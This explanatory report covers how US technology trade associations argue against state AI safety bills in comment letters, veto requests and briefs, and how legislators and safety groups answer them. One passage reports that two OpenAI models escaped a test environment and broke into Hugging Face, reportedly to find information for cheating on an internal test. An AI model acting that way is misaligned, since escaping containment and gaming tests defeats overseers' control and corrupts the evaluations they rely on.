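# How technology trade associations argue about AI safety in comments, veto letters and court briefs

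## The filings and the associations that write them

A technology trade association is an organization that companies fund to speak for them to governments and courts. Eight of them appear repeatedly in American disputes over AI regulation: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice, TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), BSA (also called The Software Alliance), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce. When a government proposes a rule on AI, these groups send a public comment to an agency, a letter asking a governor for a veto, or a brief to a court, depending on who decides next.

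The filings reuse a small set of arguments. The associations argue that the rules will cost too much, slow innovation and add to a "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company must follow all at once. They also argue that the rules violate the Constitution, are too vague or come too early, that existing law already covers the harm, or that the rules regulate AI models when they should regulate what people do with them.

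### What each recipient must do with a filing

Public comments get their legal force from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Before issuing a binding rule, an agency must usually publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Courts read this as a duty to answer significant comments, and a judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. An association that files a detailed comment is therefore trying to change the rule and also building a record for a later lawsuit. States have their own versions of the statute, and California's goes further by requiring an agency to summarize each objection and either change the proposal or explain why it did not.

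Several of the largest federal consultations on AI fall outside that duty because they were requests for information, in which an agency asks for the public's views before any rule exists and need not act on the answers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran one in February and March 2025 while it prepared its AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses, with a notice that they do not represent the government's views. The White House office opened another in September 2025, asking which existing rules hold AI back. *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025) is NetChoice's response. Axios reported in *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* that there were hundreds of comments. The US Chamber and CTA, among others, asked for a federal override of state AI laws, and NetChoice asked the administration to drop the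 voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made under President Biden.

Policy statements are another exception. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a general statement of policy without taking comments, though it may invite them. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed statement about accuracy in AI systems. NetChoice replied in July that such non-binding guidance could not substitute for a federal law overriding state laws.

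A veto request letter has no legal standing, and the governor does not have to reply to it. Once a legislature has passed a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or, in most states, let it become law unsigned. Governors normally send the legislature their reasons for a veto, which anyone can compare with the letters, although a shared argument does not prove that the governor took it from a letter. In 2024, NetChoice asked Florida Governor Ron DeSantis to veto HB 1, which would have banned social media accounts for children under 16. DeSantis vetoed it, saying a better bill was coming. NetChoice and several civil liberties groups then asked him to veto that bill, HB 3, but he signed it in March. NetChoice and CCIA sued in October.

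Associations also write to legislators while a bill is in committee. CCIA (2026) sent comments on S 9051, a New York chatbot bill, before a hearing. Committees, like governors, can disregard the comments they receive.

An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to a lawsuit but wants to influence its outcome. Judges may quote it but don't have to read it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law on children's online privacy and design, Chamber of Progress, CTA and six other groups filed one in support of NetChoice. As the plaintiff, NetChoice was in a much stronger position because the court had to rule on its claims. In an AI case, Anthropic's suit against the US Department of War, TechNet, CCIA, SIIA and the Information Technology Industry Council filed a joint amicus brief.

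Briefs supporting a trade association are not always as independent as the number of signatures suggests. The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organizations that later filed briefs supporting it in its lawsuits.

### Who the associations are and whom they represent

CCIA, founded in 1972, says its members are communications and technology firms that employ more than 1.6 million people. It runs a litigation center, which brings lawsuits and files briefs, and a research center, which estimates the industry's economic value. NetChoice, founded in 2001, represents online businesses and is known for its First Amendment lawsuits against state internet laws. It took in $22.6 million in 2024. TechNet is a network of chief executives and senior managers from over 100 companies.

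SIIA represents software and information businesses, and BSA represents companies that make software for other businesses. CTA represents consumer electronics companies and runs the CES trade show. Chamber of Progress calls itself a center-left coalition, which sets it apart in tone from NetChoice, though the two often oppose the same bills. The US Chamber represents businesses of every kind, and AI is a small part of its work.

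Five companies matter most for the AI filings, because they train frontier models (the most capable ones) or fund much of the lobbying.

OpenAI belongs to at least three of the eight associations. TechNet announced in its *Member Announcements* that OpenAI had joined, NetChoice's roster included it in January 2026, and it was one of the 44 members BSA listed in a July 2026 filing. Anthropic has joined TechNet but is not on the NetChoice roster or the BSA list.

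Google has ties to the most associations. Its *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* for 2025, a yearly list of the politically active groups to which its US policy team gives the most, includes all of the eight except BSA. Its standing at NetChoice is less clear. Cleland counted Google as a member in a declaration for NetChoice's suit over California's SB 976, a law on social media feeds for minors. The January 2026 roster lists Waymo and Wing, which belong to Google's parent Alphabet, but not Google by name.

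Amazon was also on the NetChoice roster, and on CCIA's in December 2025. Amazon and Google both sit on TechNet's executive council, and Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists both as members of Chamber of Progress. Meta was a NetChoice member in January 2026. The evidence that Meta belonged to TechNet is older. *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large platforms, relies on a membership page from January 2022.

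How much each company pays the associations is mostly unknown. Google's list gives no amounts. Amazon's *U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* puts its own federal lobbying at about $17.73 million in 2025 and its state-level spending at $9.66 million, and says it also contributes to trade associations. A shareholder proposal published by ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, objected that Amazon had named 656 groups it supported with $10,000 or more in 2023 without disclosing what it paid them. It also says Amazon belongs to the US Chamber.

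A group's funding is a poor guide to its position. Google's list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology. In response to the White House's 2025 request, the Center asked for mandatory independent audits of high-risk AI, while the US Chamber and CTA asked for fewer rules.

An association's letter does not commit its members. NetChoice closes its letters with a note that its views are not necessarily those of all its members. National Law Review's profile *Chamber of Progress* says that group's corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Meta's *Facebook Political Engagement* says membership should not be treated as endorsement.

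These disclaimers are convenient, since a company can help pay for opposition to a bill without putting its name to it. But members can also really disagree with their association. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* that OpenAI and Anthropic are lobbying for state AI laws designed to their liking. Meanwhile, NetChoice, which has OpenAI as a member, was asking Connecticut to reject a bill that included duties for frontier developers. A NetChoice letter is therefore only weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks.

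### Three subjects under one name

"AI safety" covers three different subjects in these filings.

Catastrophic risk is the narrowest of them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois define it in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was already public does not count.

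These laws cover few companies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Chatbot harm to children is a separate issue. One concern is a "companion" program that encourages self-harm or flatters a troubled teenager instead of helping. Bills on this subject have no computing threshold, so they can reach much smaller products. CCIA complained that the wording of New York's S 9051 would cover AI tutors, language apps and research tools.

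The remaining subject is discrimination in automated decisions, where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Here the duties fall on the businesses that use a system as well as those that build it, so banks, employers and landlords also have a stake.

Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's frontier law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. S 9051, by contrast, would let private individuals sue.

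A single filing can cover several kinds of AI regulation. NetChoice (2026), for example, submitted testimony against Connecticut's SB 5, which dealt with frontier models, AI companions and automated hiring. NetChoice called both the bill's definition of catastrophic risk and its standards for children's chatbots vague. Yet the two provisions govern very different conduct, and a judge could easily find one vague and the other clear.

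### What the main bills require

The table gives the central demand of each bill. The New York entry follows the bill as the legislature amended it in 2026, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares with the California and Illinois laws. The Connecticut entry follows the March 2026 committee version, as NetChoice described it in opposing the bill.

| Bill | Subject | Central requirement |
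|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers publish a risk framework; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
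| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Much the same as SB 53, but with 72 hours to report an incident, and registration with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | Much the same as the RAISE Act, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party |
| California AB 1064 (2025) | Chatbots and children | Operators may not offer a companion chatbot to a child if it could foreseeably do harm such as encouraging self-harm |
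| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Automated decisions | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; users assess the system's impact and notify the people it affects |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Automated decisions | Developers and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; users run a risk program and assess impact |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | All three | Frontier developers set up whistleblower procedures; operators limit what AI companions may do with minors; employers disclose and explain automated decisions |

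The four frontier bills differ most on outside review. SB 53 and the RAISE Act ask large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, which leaves the choice with the developer. SB 315 requires an outside audit starting in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result.

### Four verdicts

Each of the seven arguments contains a claim that someone can check against a bill's text, a court ruling, economic data or later events. An argument is *borne out* if the evidence supports its main claim. It is *partly borne out* if that claim holds for only some bills, or only in a weaker form than the associations state. It is *not borne out* if the evidence is against the claim, or if its proponents have had a fair chance to support it and have not.

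Some claims cannot be tested yet. Illinois's audits do not begin until January 1, 2028, so nobody can measure their cost. The filings also put three subjects under one name, so a conclusion about chatbot rules does not settle questions about frontier models.

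## The associations' case and how often each argument appears

Ten letters and comments that trade associations sent between May 2024 and June 2026 each contain between two and five of the seven arguments. The only argument that appears in all ten is that the rules will cost too much and slow innovation.

### The seven arguments

The innovation argument starts from the cost of building frontier models. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told the governor on behalf of NetChoice that each dollar a developer spends on compliance is "a dollar not spent on advancing AI capabilities and safety research". Investors also dislike costs they cannot estimate, so an unclear law lowers the return they expect from a company in that state. Compliance costs are harder for startups to absorb than for large companies, and developers can move to a state with clearer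 rules or none. SIIA and CTA also applied the argument to safety, predicting in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the California bill would hold back work on safety tools and push users toward less safe foreign models.

The most detailed figures come from CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), a letter about California's companion chatbot bill. Four other business groups also signed the letter. CCIA started from forecasts that AI will add between 1% and about 15% to GDP and assumed that California's tax revenue, about $266 billion, would rise in proportion. It estimated that the state would lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year by the end of the decade if it missed out on that growth. In a milder scenario, AI companies would move 2,000 jobs elsewhere, and the state would lose up to $44 million a year in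 taxes on those employees. The larger figures assume that the bill would effectively ban most practical uses of AI in California. It could do that only if its wording covered far more than companion chatbots, so this estimate depends on the vagueness argument.

The patchwork argument is that differing state laws together burden a company that sells one product nationwide. NetChoice (2026) told Connecticut's governor that "each law uses different definitions, imposes different obligations and creates different enforcement regimes". Its example was a developer that must satisfy Connecticut on frontier models, Colorado on algorithmic discrimination, Texas on prohibited purposes and California on watermarking. NetChoice argued that large companies can pay lawyers to keep track of fifty states and small ones cannot. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, sent to the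 White House in 2025, counted more than 1,100 proposed state AI laws in a single legislative session, of which nearly 200 passed. The remedy that follows is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws.

The constitutional argument is mostly about free speech. The First Amendment limits American governments' power to restrict speech or force anyone to convey a message, and companies can invoke it too. After Connecticut's senate expanded SB 5, NetChoice argued that choosing which posts to show a user is protected expression, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. It called a Surgeon General's warning that would fill 75% of the screen for thirty seconds "compelled speech of the most explicit kind". It also argued that a platform cannot treat children differently without checking everyone's age, so adults would have to give up their anonymity to read lawful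 material.

CCIA made the related argument that the state cannot bar 16- and 17-year-olds from a wide range of speech merely because a chatbot produces it. Children have a constitutional right to receive information, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors.

The vagueness argument also has a constitutional basis, in the rule that a law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Associations often use it as a practical complaint without mentioning the Constitution. AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot as one that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted "emotion-based" questions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. CCIA's letter argued that most chatbots already do the first and third, so only "emotion-based" narrows the definition, and the bill does not define that term. A program that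 asks whether a user needs anything might qualify, since a desire could be an emotion. The group called the definitions "so vague as to be unadministrable". NetChoice added that chatbots write new answers to unpredictable questions, so no operator can know in advance that its chatbot will never produce a forbidden one. That objection applies to any chatbot law.

According to the "too early" argument, lawmakers are acting before they have the knowledge or institutions that the rule needs. SIIA and CTA told California that SB 1047 assumed someone could measure the risks of a frontier model, when "measurement science and the development of metrics remain in their infancy". In Illinois, Bos objected that the state was ordering audits before anyone had written auditing standards for frontier safety or certified anyone to apply them. In U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a letter on Colorado's SB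 24-205, the Chamber complained that nobody had analyzed where existing law fell short before the legislature passed the bill. CCIA pointed to how fast the technology changes, saying that a rule written for the image generator Deep Dream might fit DALL-E badly, though only six years separated them.

The existing-law argument is that an illegal harm is still illegal when a company uses software to cause it. CCIA told the White House that "existing laws can address most aspects of AI", especially problems such as discrimination and unsafe products that occur in every industry. NetChoice cited a February 2026 memorandum in which Connecticut's attorney general explained how the state's consumer protection, privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied to AI. It concluded that a second law on the same conduct protects nobody further and leaves businesses unsure which law governs. In *House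 Bill 2094* (2025), a letter to Virginia's governor, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that lawmakers should rely on existing law and write new, risk-based rules only where it leaves a gap.

The wrong-target argument holds that the person who misuses a general-purpose model should answer for the harm, because that person chose to cause it and the model can do many things its developer never intended. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, CCIA (2024) criticized the bill for holding developers responsible for unforeseen uses "rather than focusing on the actual bad actors". SIIA and CTA argued that if developers must prevent every possible misuse, their safe course is to stop releasing adaptable models, even though adaptability is what makes the models valuable.

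### How a typical letter is built

The SIIA letter on SB 1047 has the usual parts. It opens by calling the bill "well intentioned" and mentioning that the signatories "have long supported guardrails around AI". It then raises objections about liability and missing standards, and recommends an alternative, letting the federal AI Safety Institute work out how to test frontier models. It warns that companies will consider leaving California and that American developers will lose ground abroad, and closes with an offer to talk.

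Most associations open by acknowledging the good intentions behind a bill, whatever its subject. TechNet's *AB 56 Bauer Kahan VETO REQUEST* (2025), about warning labels on social media, begins by appreciating the bill's intent to protect adolescents. CCIA's *Veto Request Letter CA AB 1836* (2024), on digital replicas of people, begins by recognizing lawmakers' "legitimate concerns". This makes it easier for a governor to reject a bill without seeming to reject its purpose. In the Illinois letter, however, Bos moved straight from the veto request to the bill's faults without praising its aims.

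Forecasts of harm to innovation often include a large number that may have little to do with the bill. In letters to the governors of Colorado and Virginia, the US Chamber gave the same estimate, that AI will contribute $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030. It did not estimate in either letter how much of that the state's bill would prevent.

The associations propose several kinds of alternatives. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) proposed that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to hold them accountable and whether the state should license them. NetChoice asked Connecticut to hold off on comprehensive AI regulation until it was clear what a federal framework would look like. *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (Richards, 2026), written for the US Chamber, opposed a Colorado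 bill on the use of personal data to set prices and wages, and asked for narrower text. CCIA asked Newsom to veto AB 1064 so that the legislature could refine it in the next session.

All of these alternatives leave companies free of the new duty for at least another year, and possibly permanently. The proposals may still be sincere. A state that doubts whether auditors exist has good reason to study the question, and CCIA could cite Virginia, which had just ordered such a study. But a governor who accepts the alternative gives up a finished bill for something that a later legislature, or Congress, may never pass.

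### Which arguments appear in which filings

The associations published the ten filings in the table on their own websites. The ten are a non-random sample of the available filings. Eight are letters asking a governor for a veto, and the other two are comments to the White House, including TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A tick means the filing makes the argument, even briefly.

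| Filing | Innovation and cost | Patchwork | Constitutional | Vagueness | Too early | Existing law | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Colorado SB 24-205, May 2024 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| SIIA with CTA, California SB 1047, August 2024 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Virginia HB 2094, February 2025 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| CCIA with four groups, California AB 1064, September 2025 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
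| CCIA, White House, October 2025 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| TechNet, White House, October 2025 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
| NetChoice, Connecticut SB 5, May 2026 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Richards for the US Chamber, Colorado HB26-1210, May 2026 | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | |
| Bos for NetChoice, Illinois SB 315, June 2026 | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| CCIA, Illinois SB 315, June 2026 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| **Total out of ten** | **10** | **6** | **2** | **4** | **6** | **5** | **1** |

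Some of these ticks are judgment calls. SIIA and CTA get a patchwork tick for praising a federal approach for its "uniformity across the nation", though they did not complain about conflicting state laws. Without that tick, the patchwork count falls to five. The "too early" count includes the US Chamber's two complaints about missing analysis, and a stricter count would be four. A request to wait for a federal law counts as patchwork because the reason for waiting is that Congress may override the state. With only ten filings, a difference of one or two between arguments means little.

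The arguments in a letter depend more on the subject of the bill than on the association that wrote it. In all three letters on frontier bills (one on SB 1047 and two on SB 315), the associations argued that the rules came too early and did not invoke the First Amendment or existing law. Few older laws deal with catastrophic risk from AI, which may explain why they left out existing law. The US Chamber made the same four arguments on both bills about discrimination in automated decisions, and existing law was prominent because anti-discrimination statutes are decades old. The associations made the constitutional argument only when a bill would control what chatbots or platforms may show to minors. Connecticut's SB 5 covered all three subjects, and NetChoice's letter on it contains five arguments, the most of any letter.

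The wrong-target argument probably appears rarely because the bills changed. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for harm that other people did with their models. Illinois's SB 315 instead covers what developers publish, report and have audited, so the associations have less reason to argue that the state is punishing the wrong party.

Two objections fall outside the seven arguments. In the letters on AB 1064 and HB26-1210, the associations opposed letting private individuals sue because they expected lawyers to stretch unclear wording. In both White House comments, the associations defended the existing law on fair use, which permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission. CCIA calculated that even a fee of a tenth of a cent per work would cost a developer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

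### How the emphasis shifts with the recipient

The associations write to the White House about America's position in the world. TechNet opened with the "global race to lead in AI" and asked the federal government for preemption, more AI experts in its agencies and "regulatory sandboxes", programs that let a company test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Neither TechNet nor CCIA made a First Amendment argument in its comments. The White House had asked which rules hold AI back, and both groups named rules that raise costs.

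The associations' letters to governors are mostly about the governor's own state. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) asked Newsom on NetChoice's behalf to veto five bills, and reminded him near the start that money from technology companies had helped close the state's budget deficit the year before. Bos warned Illinois that it would lose high-paying technology jobs. The US Chamber's letter to Virginia was largely about small businesses, and it compared HB 2094 with the state's privacy law, which explicitly exempts them. National themes also appear in these letters (SIIA and CTA told Newsom that SB 1047 would weaken national security), but they take up less space.

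In court, the associations need a legal ground for their objection, because a judge cannot strike down a law merely for being expensive. NetChoice, which usually relies on speech rights, told Connecticut that it had won court orders permanently blocking enforcement of laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio. The associations also argue about copyright in court, and CCIA announced a joint amicus brief with NetChoice and TechNet in a case about the material OpenAI used to train its models.

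Associations also make the speech argument to governors, but for a different purpose. NetChoice needed only to persuade Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, that signing SB 5 would bring a lawsuit the state might lose, even if he didn't accept its reading of the First Amendment. The constitutional objection then becomes another practical objection, like compliance spending or lost jobs.

The First Amendment does not bind the European Union, so associations cannot rely on it in Brussels. TechNet and CCIA both criticized European law in their White House comments, and neither raised free speech. TechNet objected to the "rigid classification system" of the EU's AI Act and to rules that differ between countries, which is the patchwork argument applied to countries. CCIA objected to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it lets people opt out of automated decisions and so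 reduces the savings from automation. These comments are only indirect evidence of what the groups tell European officials, because they were written for Washington and made no speech argument against American rules either. In Brussels, an association could instead cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects both freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

### Where the associations differ

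The associations disagree most clearly over how much of a bill to oppose. CCIA asked Illinois to veto SB 315 and study audits instead. Three days earlier, Bos of NetChoice had asked the governor to veto the whole bill or, if he saw merit in the rest, to remove the audit section with an amendatory veto, which lets an Illinois governor return a bill with specific changes. The two letters share some wording, but NetChoice's second option would have left the publication and reporting duties in place.

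Timing explains some of the other differences. CTA (2025) wrote to Newsom in August 2025 about five California bills, including SB 53, while they were still in the legislature, and asked him to veto them if they arrived "in their current form". Lawmakers could still win the group over with amendments. CCIA wrote about AB 1064 after that stage. Its coalition had proposed wording to the bill's author and thanked the legislature for its amendments, but asked for a veto because the two sides had not reached agreement.

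Two technology associations responded differently to Connecticut's SB 5. NetChoice asked Lamont to veto the bill, although it supported the AI Academy, the workforce programs and the research provisions and suggested passing them separately. A month later, CCIA cited the enacted law to Illinois as a model because Connecticut had chosen to examine independent verification of AI systems before requiring it. The two positions are compatible, since CCIA endorsed only that choice.

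The associations also want different amounts of preemption. CCIA told the White House that where federal law overrides state law, it should do so completely. It rejected a "floor", a federal minimum that states may exceed, because states would keep adding their own requirements. TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws governing frontier model development until a national framework exists, but would leave states some room to address high-risk consumer uses that no existing regulation covers. Under its plan, a state could perhaps still pass a chatbot law but not another law like SB 53.

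Their accounts of current regulation seem to conflict as well. In response to a White House request, CCIA said it had not identified any existing regulation that harms AI development. It was worried about proposals, including new limits on chip exports. TechNet answered the same request with pages of rules that it considers obstacles. One requires a driver to set out warning devices within ten minutes when a truck stops on the highway, which a driverless truck cannot do. Most of the difference arises because CCIA wrote about rules that make AI harder to develop, while most of TechNet's examples are rules that make it harder to use in trucks, hospitals and banks.

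Groups with different politics can take the same side. SB 1047 drew at least three separate veto requests in nine days. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. The center-left Chamber of Progress then signed a letter with NetChoice and two free-market organizations, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, according to its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). They argued that the catastrophic harms in the bill were "theoretical" while the damage to California's economy would be real. SIIA and CTA sent their requests eight days after the US Chamber's.

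### Bills the associations support

The associations also support some bills. In March 2026 CCIA (2026) led a letter in favor of California's AB 1766, a bill on school lessons about human trafficking and online safety. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups also signed the letter. The Instructional Quality Commission, a state body, must consider recommending such lessons for every grade when it next revises the health curriculum, in 2027 or later (Assembly Committee on Education, *Health curriculum framework*, 2026).

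None of the seven arguments appears in CCIA's letter. The group cited a Pew Research Center survey in which Americans had the most trouble with questions about large language models and online privacy, and it welcomed teaching children how to stay safe from deepfakes. It described the lessons as adding to the safety tools its members already provide, and warned that cutting children off from social media might harm them. The bill faced no organized industry opposition in the final votes, and LegiScan's *CA AB1766* (2026) records no votes against it in either chamber. It became law on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1766* (2026).

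Two years earlier CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, had led a similar letter for AB 2876, a bill to teach AI literacy in schools. Like the parts of Connecticut's SB 5 that NetChoice praised, both California bills give the work to public bodies and require nothing of technology companies, so the associations' support for them reveals little about which binding rules they would accept. TechNet's White House comments are more informative. TechNet proposed that regulators treat a company as meeting its key obligations if it follows the AI risk framework written by NIST, the federal standards agency. That framework is voluntary, and the industry helped to develop it.

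## The case for binding AI safety laws

The legislators who wrote the state AI laws disagree with TechNet about voluntary frameworks, arguing that the public cannot rely on a safety promise that a company is free to drop. Safety groups make the same argument to Congress, and some scholars go further, treating the industry's objections as part of an effort to control its own regulation. Within the industry, Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported bills that their own trade associations opposed.

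### Promises a company can drop

By the summer of 2024, the largest AI developers had promised the White House, and then a summit in Seoul, that they would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. SB 1047 would have made such testing compulsory in California. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended it in a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), two investment firms that had campaigned against it. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". The next year, NetChoice asked the White House to drop the commitments, which, unlike a statute, can be ended without a legislative vote.

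Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, argued that competition discourages safety testing. A developer that spends months on safety tests loses ground to a rival that skips them, so each has a reason to test less, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested. Bores told City & State (2025) that most companies already nearly met the bill's requirements. The bill was meant to set a minimum standard so that no company could gain by rushing ahead without regard to safety.

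How much a law adds to a promise depends on what the law requires, and the frontier laws mostly require a company to publish and follow a plan that it wrote itself. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described this rule as a way of forcing companies to follow their policies. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, but Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the law, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that the auditor checks only whether a company did what its plan describes. A company could fully follow a poor plan and still release a dangerous model.

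A coalition of safety and consumer groups wants Congress to close that gap. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked the Senate for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and the kind of federal floor that CCIA opposes. The groups welcomed the companies' recent voluntary agreements to allow outside scrutiny of their work, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. Bores signed as an individual.

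The letter lists demands but offers little evidence for them. It refers to "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" without naming any, though at least one was already public. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test. The incident supports the coalition's claim that danger can arise before a company releases a model. It is weaker support for the claim that companies hide such incidents, since OpenAI disclosed this one.

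The demand for a floor is also risky for the coalition. In August, Knapp (2026) warned in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that a fight over preemption could stop a federal safety law that both parties might otherwise pass. His employer, the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the September letter.

### Objections that come back with every bill

Wiener told the two investment firms that whenever California regulates anything, "some insist that the regulation will end innovation and drive companies out". He pointed to the state's data privacy law, which drew the same prediction and did not stop California from leading the technology industry. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the RAISE Act, makes the same point about New York, where opponents predicted that companies would leave over the Safe for Kids Act and the Digital Fair Repair Act. These examples don't show that the rules did no economic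 harm, since a company can stay where it is and still hire fewer people or launch a product later than it would have.

Wiener argued that leaving California would not have exempted a company from SB 1047, because the bill covered every developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could avoid the bill only by giving up its customers in what was then the world's fifth-largest economy. This is a good answer to the threat of relocation, but it does not address the cost of compliance, which a company would bear wherever it was based.

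Wiener also used the existing-law argument to support SB 1047. People harmed by an AI model, including a startup's, can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. Only the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047, and only if a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to reduce a catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe had followed. Wiener concluded, correctly, that the bill's liability was much narrower than tort liability, though developers would have faced both.

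Encode disputes the associations' claim that the law should target people who misuse AI, arguing that governments regulate both the making and the use of cars and chemicals. It adds that prosecuting someone who used a model to build a biological weapon comes too late for the victims. Encode also rejects a comparison between AI models and electricity, because electricity causes harm only after other companies have built something with it, while a model can write malicious code or help with a weapon as its developer ships it.

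The associations often propose waiting for Congress. Wiener answered this argument in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill. He wrote that apart from its vote to ban TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores argued that a state can correct a mistake faster than Congress, which passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. He conceded that fifty different sets of rules would be bad if permanent, and said he would count it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

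At the signing of Illinois's SB 315, Representative Daniel Didech, one of its sponsors, answered the complaint that the harms are theoretical by citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a city water utility in which the attackers used AI. Neither was clearly large enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. Wiener had better evidence in his reply to Lofgren, because OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models.

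The RAISE Act is a test of whether the industry objects in the same way whatever a bill contains, because its sponsors tried to learn from SB 1047. Bores sent drafts to the major developers in August and December 2024 and received marked-up copies each time. Lawmakers then amended the bill in May and June 2025. According to Encode, the bill created no new regulator and did not hold developers liable when other people modified their models. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* still listed five objections, including that the bill would "punish developers instead of malicious actors", a complaint associations had made about SB 1047.

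Other filings fit the charge less well. Only one of the ten filings in the previous section used the wrong-target argument. In Illinois, NetChoice and CCIA focused on the audits. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act OPPOSITION TESTIMONY*, asked legislators to reject the bill or at least remove the audits. Bores told Tech Brew that some opponents reject "any regulation whatsoever". That may be true of some of them, but it does not describe Bos's request.

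The New York sponsors also used the companies' own conduct against them. In August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary AI Code of Practice. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued that this showed it was "a lie" that developers could not follow rules like theirs. Nine days earlier, OpenAI (2025) had cited its signature to argue for less state regulation, asking Governor Newsom to treat signatories like itself as already compliant with California's requirements. The signatures show that large developers can meet duties of this kind, but they don't show what a second set of duties, with its own forms and deadlines, would add.

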